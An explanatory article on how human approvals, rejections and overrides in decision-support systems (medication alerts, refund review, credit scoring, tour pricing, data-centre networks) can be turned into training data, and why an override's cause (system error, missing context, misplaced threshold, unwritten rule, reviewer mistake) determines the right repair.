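# Human overrides and rejections as training signals for AI decision systems: why they are ambiguous and what they can wrongly teach

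## How approvals and overrides become training data

In a human-in-the-loop decision system, software proposes a decision and a person, called the reviewer, approves, changes or blocks it. Hospitals use such systems to suggest treatments, social networks to flag posts for possible removal, support desks to draft replies to customers, and data-centre operators to choose which failing network links to take out of service. An approval lets the proposal through unchanged, and an override is any response that changes or blocks it.

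Organisations store these responses in an override log, which is a tempting source of training data because experts produce it for free while doing their ordinary jobs. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates that 50 clinicians treating chronic illness would generate 500,000 to 750,000 records in six months, comparable to a large annotation campaign for a language model. What a system can properly learn from those records depends on the reviewers' reasons for their responses, which the log often omits.

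### A review event from start to finish

In an example from Singh and colleagues, a system reads the record of a 67-year-old patient with heart failure and proposes starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that cuts the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26%. The clinician decides against the drug and refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. Their scheme logs this as one record with seven entries: the patient's state as given to the system, the proposal, the type of response, the action the clinician took, who the clinician was, the payment contract the clinic works under, and (weeks or months later) the outcome, for instance whether the patient was admitted to hospital within 90 days. Engineers or an automatic process later use a batch of such records to change the system, which may then make a different proposal for the next similar patient.

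That scheme grew out of a live deployment, but its designers have not yet reported a test of it. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a loop that Airbnb ran with 40 customer-support agents over more than 5,000 cases. For each customer message, the system retrieved relevant policies and past cases, and a language model drafted two replies. The agent recorded which reply was better and by how much, whether they adopted it and why, which retrieved documents were relevant, and what policy or practice was missing. People and a second language model checked these notes against what the agent had actually sent to the customer. The pipeline then filtered the records and retrained the models. In one test, the filter removed 34.5% of the examples meant for the drafting model. Updates took weeks instead of three months, and the rate at which agents adopted the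 drafts rose by 4.5% over the baseline.

*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) expresses the reviewer's response as a function of the case, the machine's prediction, and the reviewer's own expertise, which can include things the machine never receives. The output is either accept or reject. A log can easily hold the case, the prediction and the response, but it rarely holds the expertise.

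### What each response reveals about the preferred action

Reviewers can respond in four ways, which differ a lot in how much they reveal about what the reviewer would have preferred.

An approval shows that the reviewer was willing to let the proposal stand. It doesn't include an alternative, so anyone who wants to treat it as a preference has to supply one. Singh and colleagues compare the approved proposal with a default action, roughly what the clinician would have done anyway.

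A rejection blocks the proposal entirely. If the log also records what the reviewer did instead, as with the referral to the cardiologist, the rejection yields a complete preference pair, a record that the reviewer preferred one action to another in the same situation. If the log holds only the word "reject", the pair is missing its preferred action, which could be any other available option, including doing nothing.

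A modification keeps part of the proposal and changes the rest. Singh and colleagues regard it as the most informative response, and I think that's hard to dispute if you count what can be learned from it. Say the system proposes a dose of 40 mg and the reviewer enters 30 mg. The record shows that the reviewer preferred 30 mg to 40 mg, that 40 mg was nearly right (the reviewer adjusted it rather than rejecting it), and that a lower dose was better.

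An interruption stops a system while it is acting, as when a safety driver takes the wheel. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) worked out how a robot could learn from someone pressing its off switch. They treat the press as a choice between two courses of events. In one, the robot does what it did up to the press and then stays still. In the other, it carries on with what it was about to do. Whoever pressed the switch preferred the first, but the robot still can't tell from this what it should have done or which of its earlier steps caused the trouble. Jeon and colleagues also warn that the learner has to guess which options the person had in mind, and that a wrong guess can lead to wrong conclusions about what the person wants.

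### Corrected labels

Two kinds of machine learning come up throughout this subject. Supervised learning takes examples that come with the right answer, called the label, and adjusts a model until its own answers come close to the labels. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward for what it did, and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, to increase its total reward.

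The simplest way to learn from an override is to treat it as a corrected label and retrain the system with supervised learning. This suits content moderation, the running example of Punzi and colleagues, because the system has only two options. A moderator who rejects "flag this post" has supplied the label "don't flag". With more than two options, a rejection alone doesn't identify the correct label, so the log must also record the reviewer's own choice.

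Gaikwad and Doke (2025), in *NPO*, use a very light version of this for data-centre networks. Each scenario has a score between 0 and 1, standing for the system's confidence in its recommended action. An approval counts as the label 1 and an override as the label 0, and each response moves the score a fixed fraction η of the way towards the label:

new score = old score + η × (label − old score)

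With η at 0.1, one override lowers a score of 0.80 to 0.72, and an approval the next time raises it to about 0.75. Over many responses, the score hovers around the share of approvals. (Gaikwad and Doke also claim that the gap between score and label shrinks to zero, but that can only happen if operators always respond to a given scenario in the same way.) So a score of 0.7 means that operators approved the action about seven times in ten. The update rule uses no information about whether the action was right.

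### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A system can record which of two actions a reviewer preferred, rather than whether one action was right or wrong, and learn a score from many such pairs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made this work at scale in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. They used supervised learning to train a neural network, the reward model, to score the preferred clips higher. They then used reinforcement learning to train the agent to earn high scores from the reward model, so people had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did. This two-stage method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it later became a standard way to train language models.

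To get from choices to scores one needs a formula that links them. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. In the textbook version, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, each option has a positive strength *p*, and a judge picks *a* over *b* with probability *p*(*a*) / (*p*(*a*) + *p*(*b*)). If we write each strength as e raised to a score *r*, this becomes

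P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. It equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as *a*'s score rises above the other. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

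Suppose reviewers faced the same choice 100 times and picked *a* in 80 cases. Fitting the model means finding the difference in scores, *d*, that makes those 100 choices most probable. This is the *d* for which the formula gives exactly 0.8. The odds are then 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, and *d* is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln 4, or about 1.39. A 50–50 split would give a *d* of 0, and a 99-to-1 split would give about 4.6.

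The figure of 1.39 depends on an assumption about how reliably people choose, and the choices alone can't show which assumption is right. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even on easy comparisons. Under that assumption, 5 of the 80 choices for *a* and 5 of the 20 for *b* are random. The remaining 90 split 75 to 15, or 5 to 1, so the difference is ln 5, about 1.61. Jeon and colleagues multiply the difference by a factor β that represents how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 2, the original 80 to 20 split implies a difference of only 0.69.

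In this scheme, an override makes the reviewer's action the winner and the proposal the loser. Jeon and colleagues showed that corrections and off-switch presses can also be treated as choices from a set of options, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still models emergency stops this way.

Preferring one option to another doesn't necessarily mean approving it. In the Airbnb work, when Zhao and colleagues trained the drafting model on pairs where agents had a clear preference, its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its citation accuracy fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they kept only pairs in which the agent had also adopted the reply, helpfulness was 0.718 and citation accuracy was 0.137. Agents had evidently preferred some replies that they weren't prepared to send.

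### Direct rewards

A shorter route skips the reward model and uses the response itself as the reward. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, do this with interruptions. Every step the robot takes earns 0, except the step just before a person intervenes, which earns −1. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that avoids interventions. (Makers of coding assistants do something similar when they reward suggestions that users accept.)

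Luo and colleagues' method doesn't simply copy the person, because people don't act well in an emergency. They give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to slam on the brakes, when it should learn to stay out of that situation. Their method can therefore do better than the person who supervises it. On a simulated walking task, the supervising policy could reach only about 20% of the reference score, but the robot trained under it reached about 103%.

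But this worked because the simulated supervisor tended to step in when the robot's action really was worse than the alternative. When interventions came at random moments, the figure was about 19%. Random timing did less damage elsewhere (on a hopping task with a similarly weak supervisor, the figure fell from 108% to 75%), but the timing clearly carries much of the information.

The timing of people's interventions was at least good enough for learning in one real-world test, where a person supervised a robot arm as it learned to fit a peg into a hole. After about 20 minutes, the robot succeeded every time. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) examined timing more closely, with eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The robot's action at the moment of an intervention was about as good as its actions at other moments, and people stepped in when progress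 had stalled for a while. Eight people is a small sample, but if the pattern holds, the −1 often falls on a step no worse than those around it, and the algorithm has to infer that the trouble began earlier.

Teegavarapu and colleagues reward the same event differently, giving a bonus to the steps the person took while in control. They exclude that bonus from the estimates for earlier steps, because otherwise the robot would learn to repeat the actions that made the person step in.

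### Changes by hand

An engineer can also read the log and edit the system directly. Suppose a data-centre system proposes removing a link whenever its score passes 0.6, and operators reject most of the proposals that score between 0.6 and 0.7. The engineer raises the threshold to 0.7, which stops those proposals without retraining. Gaikwad and Doke automate this adjustment. Their system picks among five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, counting each approval as a success for the threshold in use and each override as a failure.

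In Gaikwad and Doke's design, the company's safety policies, such as a ban on removing links that have little backup, sit in a separate module that learning does not change. They describe a case in which a policy allows removal below a certain level of bandwidth, but operators keep refusing such removals at off-peak hours. The system lowers its scores for those cases, but the written policy stays the same until a person rewrites it. If the policy was at fault, the learned scores hide the flaw without fixing it.

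### The assumption behind all four routes

By default, all of these routes assume that the response indicates the quality of the proposal. A label of 0, a reward of −1 or a higher threshold makes sense if an override means that the action was bad. Gaikwad and Doke are unusually explicit about this, writing that the trustworthiness of feedback "is assumed" on the grounds that data-centre operators work under audits and formal investigations of failures. They leave weighing unreliable feedback to future work.

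The Bradley-Terry model assumes that reviewers sometimes pick the worse option, and do so less often as the gap in quality widens. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents it as a model of a noisy or unreliable labeller. The model does not account for reviewers who reject a good proposal for a shared reason unrelated to its merits, such as a company rule. Suppose a clinic requires a cardiologist's signature before anyone starts the heart drug, and 80 clinicians in 100 refer the patient for that reason alone. The formula then gives a difference of 1.39 in favour of referral. More data would not help, because 800 referrals in 1,000 would give the same 1.39 with more confidence.

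Approvals are ambiguous too. Singh and colleagues imagine three clinicians who receive a system's proposal to start a patient on a drug. An experienced internist checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and approves. A nurse practitioner two years out of training agrees with the evidence but has never started this drug on his own, so he refers the patient. A third clinician, also early in her career, approves because she approves 95% of the system's proposals. A system that takes these responses at face value counts two for the drug and one against. Singh and colleagues consider only the internist's response reliable evidence about the drug.

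## What an override can mean, and the repair each meaning calls for

The right repair after an override depends on why the reviewer disagreed with the system. For example, an online shop might use software that estimates the chance that each refund claim is false and proposes a refusal when that chance is above 50%. A reviewer would then either confirm the refusal or override it by paying the customer.

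In one month the system proposes 200 refusals, and reviewers reverse 60 of them. A manager goes through all 60 with the reviewers and works out why they reversed each one.

| Cause | What happened | Reversals | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| System error | The courier's record showed that the item had come back, but the system counted it as missing | 15 | Correct the model |
| Missing context | The customer had reported a fault by phone, and the system doesn't receive phone notes | 20 | Add the input |
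| Misplaced limit | The estimate was sound, at between 50% and 60%, but the shop would rather pay claims as doubtful as that | 12 | Move the limit |
| Unencoded rule | A contract promises business customers a refund within 60 days, whatever the reason | 8 | Write the rule |
| Reviewer mistake | The reviewer misread the purchase date and paid a claim that should have failed | 5 | Leave the model alone |

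The log alone suggests an error rate of 30%, or 60 out of 200. The model's own error rate is 7.5%, because in only 15 cases did it go wrong on the facts it had. (Both figures leave out any wrong refusals that reviewers confirmed.)

The 7.5% understates the shop's problem, because 55 of the 200 refusals were wrong by its own standards. Whether the cause was a weak model or a missing phone note makes no difference to the customer, but it matters a lot for choosing a repair. A perfect model would have prevented 15 reversals, while a feed of phone notes might have prevented 20. If engineers retrain the model on all 60 reversals as corrected labels, 45 of those labels will push it to compensate for problems outside the model.

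### Errors and missing facts

Retraining on corrected labels suits the 15 system errors, since each label pairs the facts the system had with the right answer. It still helps to know which part of the system failed. *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prices group tours for a municipal tourism company. Most orders arrive as screenshots of chat messages. Software turns the screenshot into text, a language model extracts the facts and picks the pricing rule that fits them, and ordinary code calculates the total. Some wrong prices started with garbled text from the screenshot. Better text recognition would fix those, but training the model to pick rules better would do little for an order with an unreadable date.

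The same system shows why missing context needs a different repair. Some discounts depend on evidence such as a military ID or a certificate of local employment, which customers rarely mention in the order. The system picks the ordinary price, and an operator who knows about the ID picks the discounted one. Each choice is reasonable given the information it was based on, and training on order texts can't reveal an ID that the texts don't mention. Zhang and colleagues suggest marking these discounts as needing further proof, so the operator checks before confirming the price.

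Singh and colleagues describe a patient who tells the clinician that he hasn't been taking his medication, which the chart doesn't show. They would expand the patient record that the system receives. This is often harder than retraining, because somebody has to ask the patient and record the answer in a form the system can use. For a rare fact, it may be less work to keep relying on the reviewer.

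### Misplaced limits and unwritten rules

A system can have all the facts, estimate the risk correctly and still propose the wrong decision if someone has chosen the wrong level of risk at which the decision changes. In the refund example, about 45 of every 100 claims with an estimated 55% chance of being false are honest. Whether the shop should refuse such claims depends on how much it minds turning away honest customers compared with paying false claims, which more data about claims can't determine.

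In bank lending, a credit score ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay, and the bank lends to those who score above a cut-off. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, gives a hypothetical example. Applicants with a score of 200 once produced 60 good accounts for every bad one, but later produce only 30. If the odds have worsened in the same proportion at every score, the model still ranks applicants correctly, and the bank can raise its cut-off to the score that now gives 60 to 1.

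The OCC also considered a worse change, in which the odds fall and a higher score adds less safety than before. The model is then worse at telling good applicants from bad ones. Moving the cut-off might still limit losses, but the bank would turn away more good customers, and it may need a new model. In either situation, a loan officer who notices the bad accounts and starts declining people with a score of 200 would produce the same kind of override.

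An organisational rule, such as a clinic's requirement for a cardiologist's signature, applies regardless of the merits of the case. Singh and colleagues would add the rule to the organisational information given to the reward model, which would then have to learn from examples how the rule affects decisions. If a rule has no exceptions, writing it directly into the system seems simpler and safer.

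Zhang and colleagues use a language model to turn each written pricing policy into a tree of conditions, in which every complete path leads to one price. A manager can inspect, correct and publish the tree. The process takes about a minute per policy, compared with about 20 minutes when a developer had to write the code. A written rule applies from the next order, and the company can withdraw it the day a contract ends. A model that had learned the same rule from rejections would need new responses to unlearn it.

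### Overrides that call for no change to the model

Sometimes the reviewer agrees with the proposal but can't carry it out. Singh and colleagues describe a clinician who has no time to counsel the patient during the visit and plans to do it the following week. Their scheme drops this kind of override from the training data. The recommendation was fine, but the clinic might want to fix its appointment times or have the system repeat the proposal the next week.

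When a reviewer overrides a proposal for lack of skill or confidence, the reviewer needs help. Singh and colleagues would show their inexperienced nurse practitioner the same proposal again with the safety checks already done: the patient's kidney function and potassium are in range, the starting dose is 10 mg a day, and a repeat blood test is due on day 14. If engineers count his referral as evidence against the drug, they risk suppression bias, in which the system learns to avoid correct recommendations that reviewers couldn't carry out.

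Reviewers also make mistakes, and some are systematic, unlike the misread purchase date. In the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), a collection of statements on credit scoring in mortgage lending, the researcher Dan Immergluck cites the Deposit Guaranty case, in which a lender had favoured non-minority applicants in its overrides. A model trained on those overrides would learn the same discrimination. The repair is to train and supervise the reviewers and to compare how they treat similar applicants.

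Outside pressure is harder to deal with. A clinic that earns a fee for every visit gains money from a referral to a cardiologist, and the referring clinician also avoids some perceived liability. Under a contract that pays for results, the clinic has an incentive to avoid the referral. Singh and colleagues give the reward model the payment contract as an input, so that it can learn different values for the same action under different contracts. This at least keeps the pressure visible, but it could also build the pressure into the recommendations, because a model that has learned to score referrals highly under fee-for-service contracts will keep proposing them there. If the clinic wants recommendations that serve the patient, it has to keep the fee from affecting the score.

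### When the system predicts something other than what the organisation decides

A worker may also override an accurate prediction because it is about something other than what the worker has to decide. *Training Towards Critical Use* (2023) deals with child maltreatment screening, where workers use a model's prediction to help decide how to respond to a report. Suppose the model predicts whether a court will remove the child from home within two years, while the worker has to decide whether someone should visit the family now. The worker may send a visitor to a family with a low score because the children need help this week, and the model's prediction could still be correct.

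Researchers usually test whether people rely on a model sensibly by comparing their decisions with a right answer that suits both what the model predicts and what the person is trying to achieve. The paper starts from the premise that settings like social work often have no such answer. It reports a randomised online experiment in which novices practised making screening decisions with the model's help. They came to disagree with the model in patterns like those of experienced workers, and their explanations drew on written case narratives that the model didn't have.

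So the same decision can involve both missing context and a mismatched target. Giving the model the narratives would repair only the missing context. In the hypothetical example, the model would forecast removal from home more accurately, but it still wouldn't assess whether the family needs a visit.

A lender may reject an applicant for reasons other than credit risk. The OCC describes a bank that wants customers who carry a balance from month to month. People who pay in full each month are good credit risks, but the bank earns less from them, so it declines some despite their high credit scores. If engineers treated those refusals as corrections to the credit model, it would learn that reliable payers are bad risks. The bank instead uses a second model to predict who will carry a balance, and bases its decisions on both scores.

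Another gap is that credit scores predict the chance of default well but generally don't predict the size of the loss, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's guidance to examiners on scoring (FDIC, 2024). Suppose two applicants each have a 2% chance of default, one with a credit line of $1,000 and the other with $20,000. If a default costs the bank the whole line, the expected losses are $20 and $400. A loan officer could sensibly approve the first applicant and decline the second, and retraining the model to give them different chances of default would make it less accurate.

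The repair for a mismatch is to predict what the organisation cares about, to add a separate prediction for what the first one leaves out, or to treat the prediction as one consideration among several. Retraining on the overrides instead turns the score into a blend of the original prediction and whatever else influenced the reviewers, and nobody can check that blend against defaults, court removals or any other single outcome.

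### How published classifications divide the causes

Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five categories, each tied to the part of the system it should change:

- Context overrides rest on patient information that the system lacked, and expand the patient record.
- Judgement overrides come from clinicians who had the same information and disagreed, and update the reward model.
- Workflow overrides come from a lack of time, staff or tools, and drop out of the training data.
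- Protocol overrides follow an institutional rule, and expand the information about the organisation.
- Capability overrides come from a lack of skill or confidence, and update a separate model of what each clinician can do.

The judgement category is the weakest of the five. Its example is an experienced internist who rejects the heart drug because the patient's potassium is 5.6. If the system had that value and gave it too little weight, this looks like an ordinary system error. If the blood test came back after the system made its proposal, this is a case of missing context. If two competent clinicians would disagree about what to do at 5.6, it is a difference of judgement, and it's less obvious that the model should move towards whichever clinician happened to be on duty. The five categories also don't include a separate place for a simple slip by the reviewer or a threshold set at the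 wrong level.

Zhang and colleagues classify overrides by where in the process the operator steps in. At level 1 the operator chooses a different path within a pricing policy, and at level 2 a different policy. At level 3 the operator corrects an earlier step, either the list of attractions and services in the order or the way the system bundled them into products. The operator's click identifies the level, so nobody has to infer it.

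Zhang and colleagues report that, in 3,842 screenshot orders from the second half of 2025, operators edited the list in 1,842 (47.9%) and changed the bundling in another 108 (2.8%). Among the remaining 1,892 orders, they switched policy in 107 (5.7%). In total, operators made at least one of these changes in 2,057 orders (about 54%). For level 1, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on a smaller set of orders with consistent information, where 14.8% of 2,598 priced items didn't match a price in the company's records. This percentage can't be added to the others because it counts items instead of orders and comes from a set that excludes the messier cases.

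Reading the 54% as an error rate would be a serious mistake. Zhang and colleagues attribute the frequent list edits to tour coordinators, who often leave things out of an order or revise it after sending it, rather than to system errors. That's plausible, but operators also use the same type of edit to fix items that the language model extracted wrongly, and the published count doesn't separate the two. Level 1 is similarly ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues define it as correcting the language model's errors, yet they trace some of the mismatches to the missing military IDs and certificates. The level records where the operator made the change, which is only a clue to the cause.

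Bank supervisors classify overrides by both direction and reason. In the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), whose text dates from March 2007, a high-side override declines an applicant who scored above the cut-off, and a low-side override approves one who scored below it. The reason can be informational (somebody learned a fact that the score leaves out), policy (management set a special rule for certain applications) or intuitional (somebody relied on judgement instead of the model). The OCC's 1997 guidance listed the same three reasons, gave large deposits at the bank as an example of extra information, and described intuitive overrides as resting on "gut feeling".

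The FDIC and the OCC calculate the high-side and low-side override rates separately, each as a share of the applicants on that side of the cut-off. Suppose 700 applicants score above the cut-off and the bank declines 14 of them, while 300 score below it and the bank approves 60. The high-side rate is 2% and the low-side rate is 20%. The overall rate of 7.4% would not show that the bank overrides its cut-off for one in five of the applicants who score below it.

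The OCC also objected to a practice that made override rates look lower. Some banks sent applicants with scores between 190 and 210 to an analyst and then left them out of the override analysis. The OCC wanted those banks to use 210 as the cut-off when counting overrides, so that the analysis would include the marginal cases, which show whether a limit is in the right place.

The table below roughly matches the three schemes to the causes in this section. A dash means that a scheme has no clear place for the cause.

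| Cause | Singh and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | US bank supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System error | Judgement | Levels 1 to 3 | Intuitional |
| Missing context | Context | Level 1 or 3 | Informational |
| Misplaced limit | – | – | No reason of its own, but can raise the high-side or low-side rate |
| Unencoded rule | Protocol | – | Policy |
| Workflow obstacle | Workflow | – | – |
| Lack of skill | Capability | – | Intuitional |
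| Reviewer mistake | – | – | Intuitional |

An override is labeled "intuitional" whether the loan officer spotted a real flaw in the model or disliked the applicant. To know which of these overrides to learn from, a bank has to look at how the accounts turned out.

### What US bank supervisors infer from frequent overrides

Bank supervisors have drawn different conclusions from a high override rate. In 1997 the OCC told banks to set maximum rates and to watch override levels for signs that a model was missing important factors. The FDIC stressed discipline more, warning that a high volume of overrides is "equivalent to having no cut-off score". Both accepted a temporary rise while a bank moves to a new system. The Federal Reserve's Credit Scoring Committee suggested that a high rate points to a mismatch between the scoring system and the lender's policies or objectives, in the statement that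 contributors to the San Francisco collection had to answer.

The FDIC also treats a lack of exceptions as a possible warning sign. If loan officers never depart from the lending policy, the policy may be too vague to set clear limits.

The guidance in force in 2026 doesn't mention overrides, so it gives no interpretation of how often they happen. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) contains the text, which the three agencies issued jointly on 17 April 2026 to replace their main guidance from 2011. On the same day, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The new guidance does treat feedback from a model's users as valuable, and it advises banks to compare a model's outputs with actual outcomes. If the two keep diverging, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

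The new guidance isn't binding, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes simple rule-based software, generative AI and AI agents. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

Supervisors elsewhere have firmer rules. In *Input and Output Overrides*, the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates requires institutions to treat a model as unfit for purpose if people override it frequently and materially, and to recalibrate or replace it. In the refund example, this rule could lead the shop to replace its model because nobody had connected the phone notes. The Central Bank of Bahrain's (2008) rules for credit ratings seem more sensible on this point because they require banks to identify overrides and track their performance separately, which gives some evidence of whether the overrides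 were right.

### Where the categories overlap

Singh and colleagues concede that overrides rarely fit neatly into one category, so they propose a classifier that gives each override a probability for each of the five types, such as 60% context and 40% judgement.

Some of the overlap arises because different repairs can remove the same override. Suppose the refund system puts the chance of a false claim at 55%, and the missing phone note would have brought it down to 10%. Adding the note would fix the proposal. So would raising the limit to 60%, which an engineer could do in an afternoon. But the higher limit would also let through every other claim estimated between 50% and 60%, including many the shop might have good reason to refuse.

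Rules and limits are also hard to distinguish, because many rules contain a limit. In Gaikwad and Doke, data-centre operators kept refusing off-peak removals that the written policy allowed. The policy's bandwidth limit may have been wrong, the company may have had an unwritten exception for those hours, or the operators may have had information about off-peak traffic that the system lacked.

An override can also have several causes, each sufficient on its own. The inexperienced nurse practitioner might work at a clinic that requires a cardiologist's signature, and he might also have no time to explain the drug that day. Training him would be worthwhile, but he would still refer the patient. The refund table may hide similar overlaps because it lists only one cause for each reversal. If 6 of the 20 customers who had phoned about a fault were also business customers with a contractual right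 to a refund, adding only a feed of phone notes would leave the system without the contract rule that settles those 6 cases. If the shop had added the contract rule first, the feed would have prevented only 14 more reversals.

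## What field studies show about why people override and how often they are right

Field studies show that the quality of overrides varies widely. Doctors who override medication alerts are often right, while most judges who override a prediction in bail decisions would do better to follow it. Researchers can seldom go through each override with the person who made it, as the manager of the refund shop could with all 60 reversals. They usually arrive months later and ask experts to read the case files, or look at how each case turned out. Often their only evidence of why a reviewer overrode the system is a reason the reviewer picked from a menu.

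### Medication alerts

Most of the evidence comes from medicine. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software checks the order against a database of doses, allergies and drug interactions, and shows an alert if it finds a problem. The alert is in effect a proposal to change the order, so a doctor who keeps the order overrides the alert.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (2026) reports that staff overrode 98% of the 850,672 medication alerts they saw in 2023.

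The override rate depends heavily on how hard it is to override. At the hospital in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered them, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1%. The hospital assigned different kinds of problem to different levels, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement. But the gap is so wide that an override rate means little without knowing how difficult the system made it to override.

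To find out how often clinicians were right to override, researchers usually have experts check a sample of overrides against the patients' charts and a list of criteria. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) sampled the primary-care clinicians who overrode most often. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) looked at alerts about drugs that are risky for people with weak kidneys. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (Rehr, Wong and colleagues, 2018) examined intensive-care overrides for which the clinician had chosen the reason "Inaccurate warning". PSNet's *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (2020) reports the results of a study by Edrees and colleagues of a newly installed ordering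 system.

| Study | Overrides | Who assessed them | Share appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight and colleagues | 496, drug interactions | Pharmacist | 68.2% |
| Cho and colleagues | 289, kidney alerts | Physicians | 29.4% |
| Rehr and colleagues | 93, doses, allergies and interactions | Pharmacist and research assistant | 66% |
| Edrees and colleagues, in PSNet | Drawn from over 16,000 interaction alerts | Chart reviewers | 45.4% |

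The share of appropriate overrides varies even more among the studies that Poly and colleagues collected. For kidney alerts, it ranges from 12% to 87.5% in their table, although the lower end is 27% in their abstract. Karen Nanji's team found that just 2.2% of kidney alert overrides were appropriate in a large teaching hospital, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden*.

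The share of overrides judged appropriate clearly depends on the assessors' criteria, which explain some of the variation between studies. Rehr and colleagues counted an interaction override as inappropriate if the drugs put the patient at risk of the harm, however rare that harm was. They judged none of the 15 interaction overrides in their sample appropriate, compared with 82% and 84% in two other intensive-care studies that Poly and colleagues list. The samples also differ, since Rehr and colleagues looked only at overrides with one particular stated reason.

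The experts' assessments do correlate with harm. In one of those intensive-care studies, potential or definite harm from drugs followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones. If 800 of 1,000 overrides were appropriate, which is close to the share in that study, such harm would follow about 33 of the 200 inappropriate overrides and about 22 of the 800 appropriate ones. About 40% of the harm would then follow overrides that experts endorsed, so a bad outcome would be weak evidence that a particular override was wrong.

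### How much credit the clinicians deserve

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewed 382 alerts from the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged that 28 of the alerts (7.3%) suited the patient's condition and that physicians had responded appropriately to 353 (92.4%).

A score of 92.4% sounds like good judgement. But a physician who overrode every alert without reading it would have been right about 354 times, because 354 of the alerts were irrelevant. The share of appropriate overrides therefore mostly measures how bad the alerts were. A better test of the physicians is how they treated the 28 relevant alerts. They followed 13 and overrode 15. (Twenty-eight is a small number, and Park and colleagues had deliberately picked drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so alerts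 in general may be better than this.)

The log was also an inaccurate record of what the physicians had done. It listed 200 of the 382 alerts as overridden and 182 as accepted. Park and colleagues counted 355 overrides from the charts, because many physicians had dropped the order when the alert appeared and then entered it again within 48 hours. At least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were therefore overrides.

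The logged response was also almost unrelated to whether the alert was relevant. Alerts were relevant in 7% of logged overrides and 7.7% of logged acceptances, so an engineer who treated a logged acceptance as a sign of a good alert would have learned almost nothing from it.

The assessors often disagreed before they discussed a case. On the kappa scale, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.47 on the alerts and 0.28 on the physicians' responses. Poly and colleagues report scores of 0.79 to 0.97 in other studies. A high score means that assessors applied the criteria in the same way, but the criteria could still be wrong.

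### Why clinicians override

Many ordering systems ask clinicians for a reason when they override. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the two most common reasons were that the clinician would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Some of the rarer reasons closely match the causes in the refund example. An out-of-date medication list is missing context, an insurer's refusal to pay for the suggested drug is an outside rule, and a misread prescription is a system error.

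"Will monitor" is much harder to interpret. The clinician may agree that the risk is real and accept it, may think the alert's limit is too cautious, or may just want to dismiss the message. Poly and colleagues point out that nobody confirmed that the monitoring took place.

The override reason "tolerated before" seems to reflect context the software lacks, and one recent set of figures supports that reading. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of common anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians overrode 60% of the 1,412 alerts for patients who had taken such drugs before, but only 4% of the other 949. Prior use evidently matters a lot to clinicians, although these counts don't show whether it made the drugs safe. *Identifying false-positive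 drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) uses records of earlier doses to pick out false allergy alerts, which would fix the software by giving it a fact clinicians already use.

The stated reason can also be wrong. Poly and colleagues describe a clinician who overrode an alert about a patient's recorded reaction to the antibiotic vancomycin. The clinician's stated reason was that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble, but the patient developed a rash.

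Rehr and colleagues studied the override reason "Inaccurate warning", which would let a hospital find and fix bad alerts if clinicians marked them with it. Clinicians chose it for only 268 of 26,501 overrides (1%), and only 22 of the 493 clinicians who overrode alerts ever used it. In a third of the cases the researchers assessed, the override was inappropriate.

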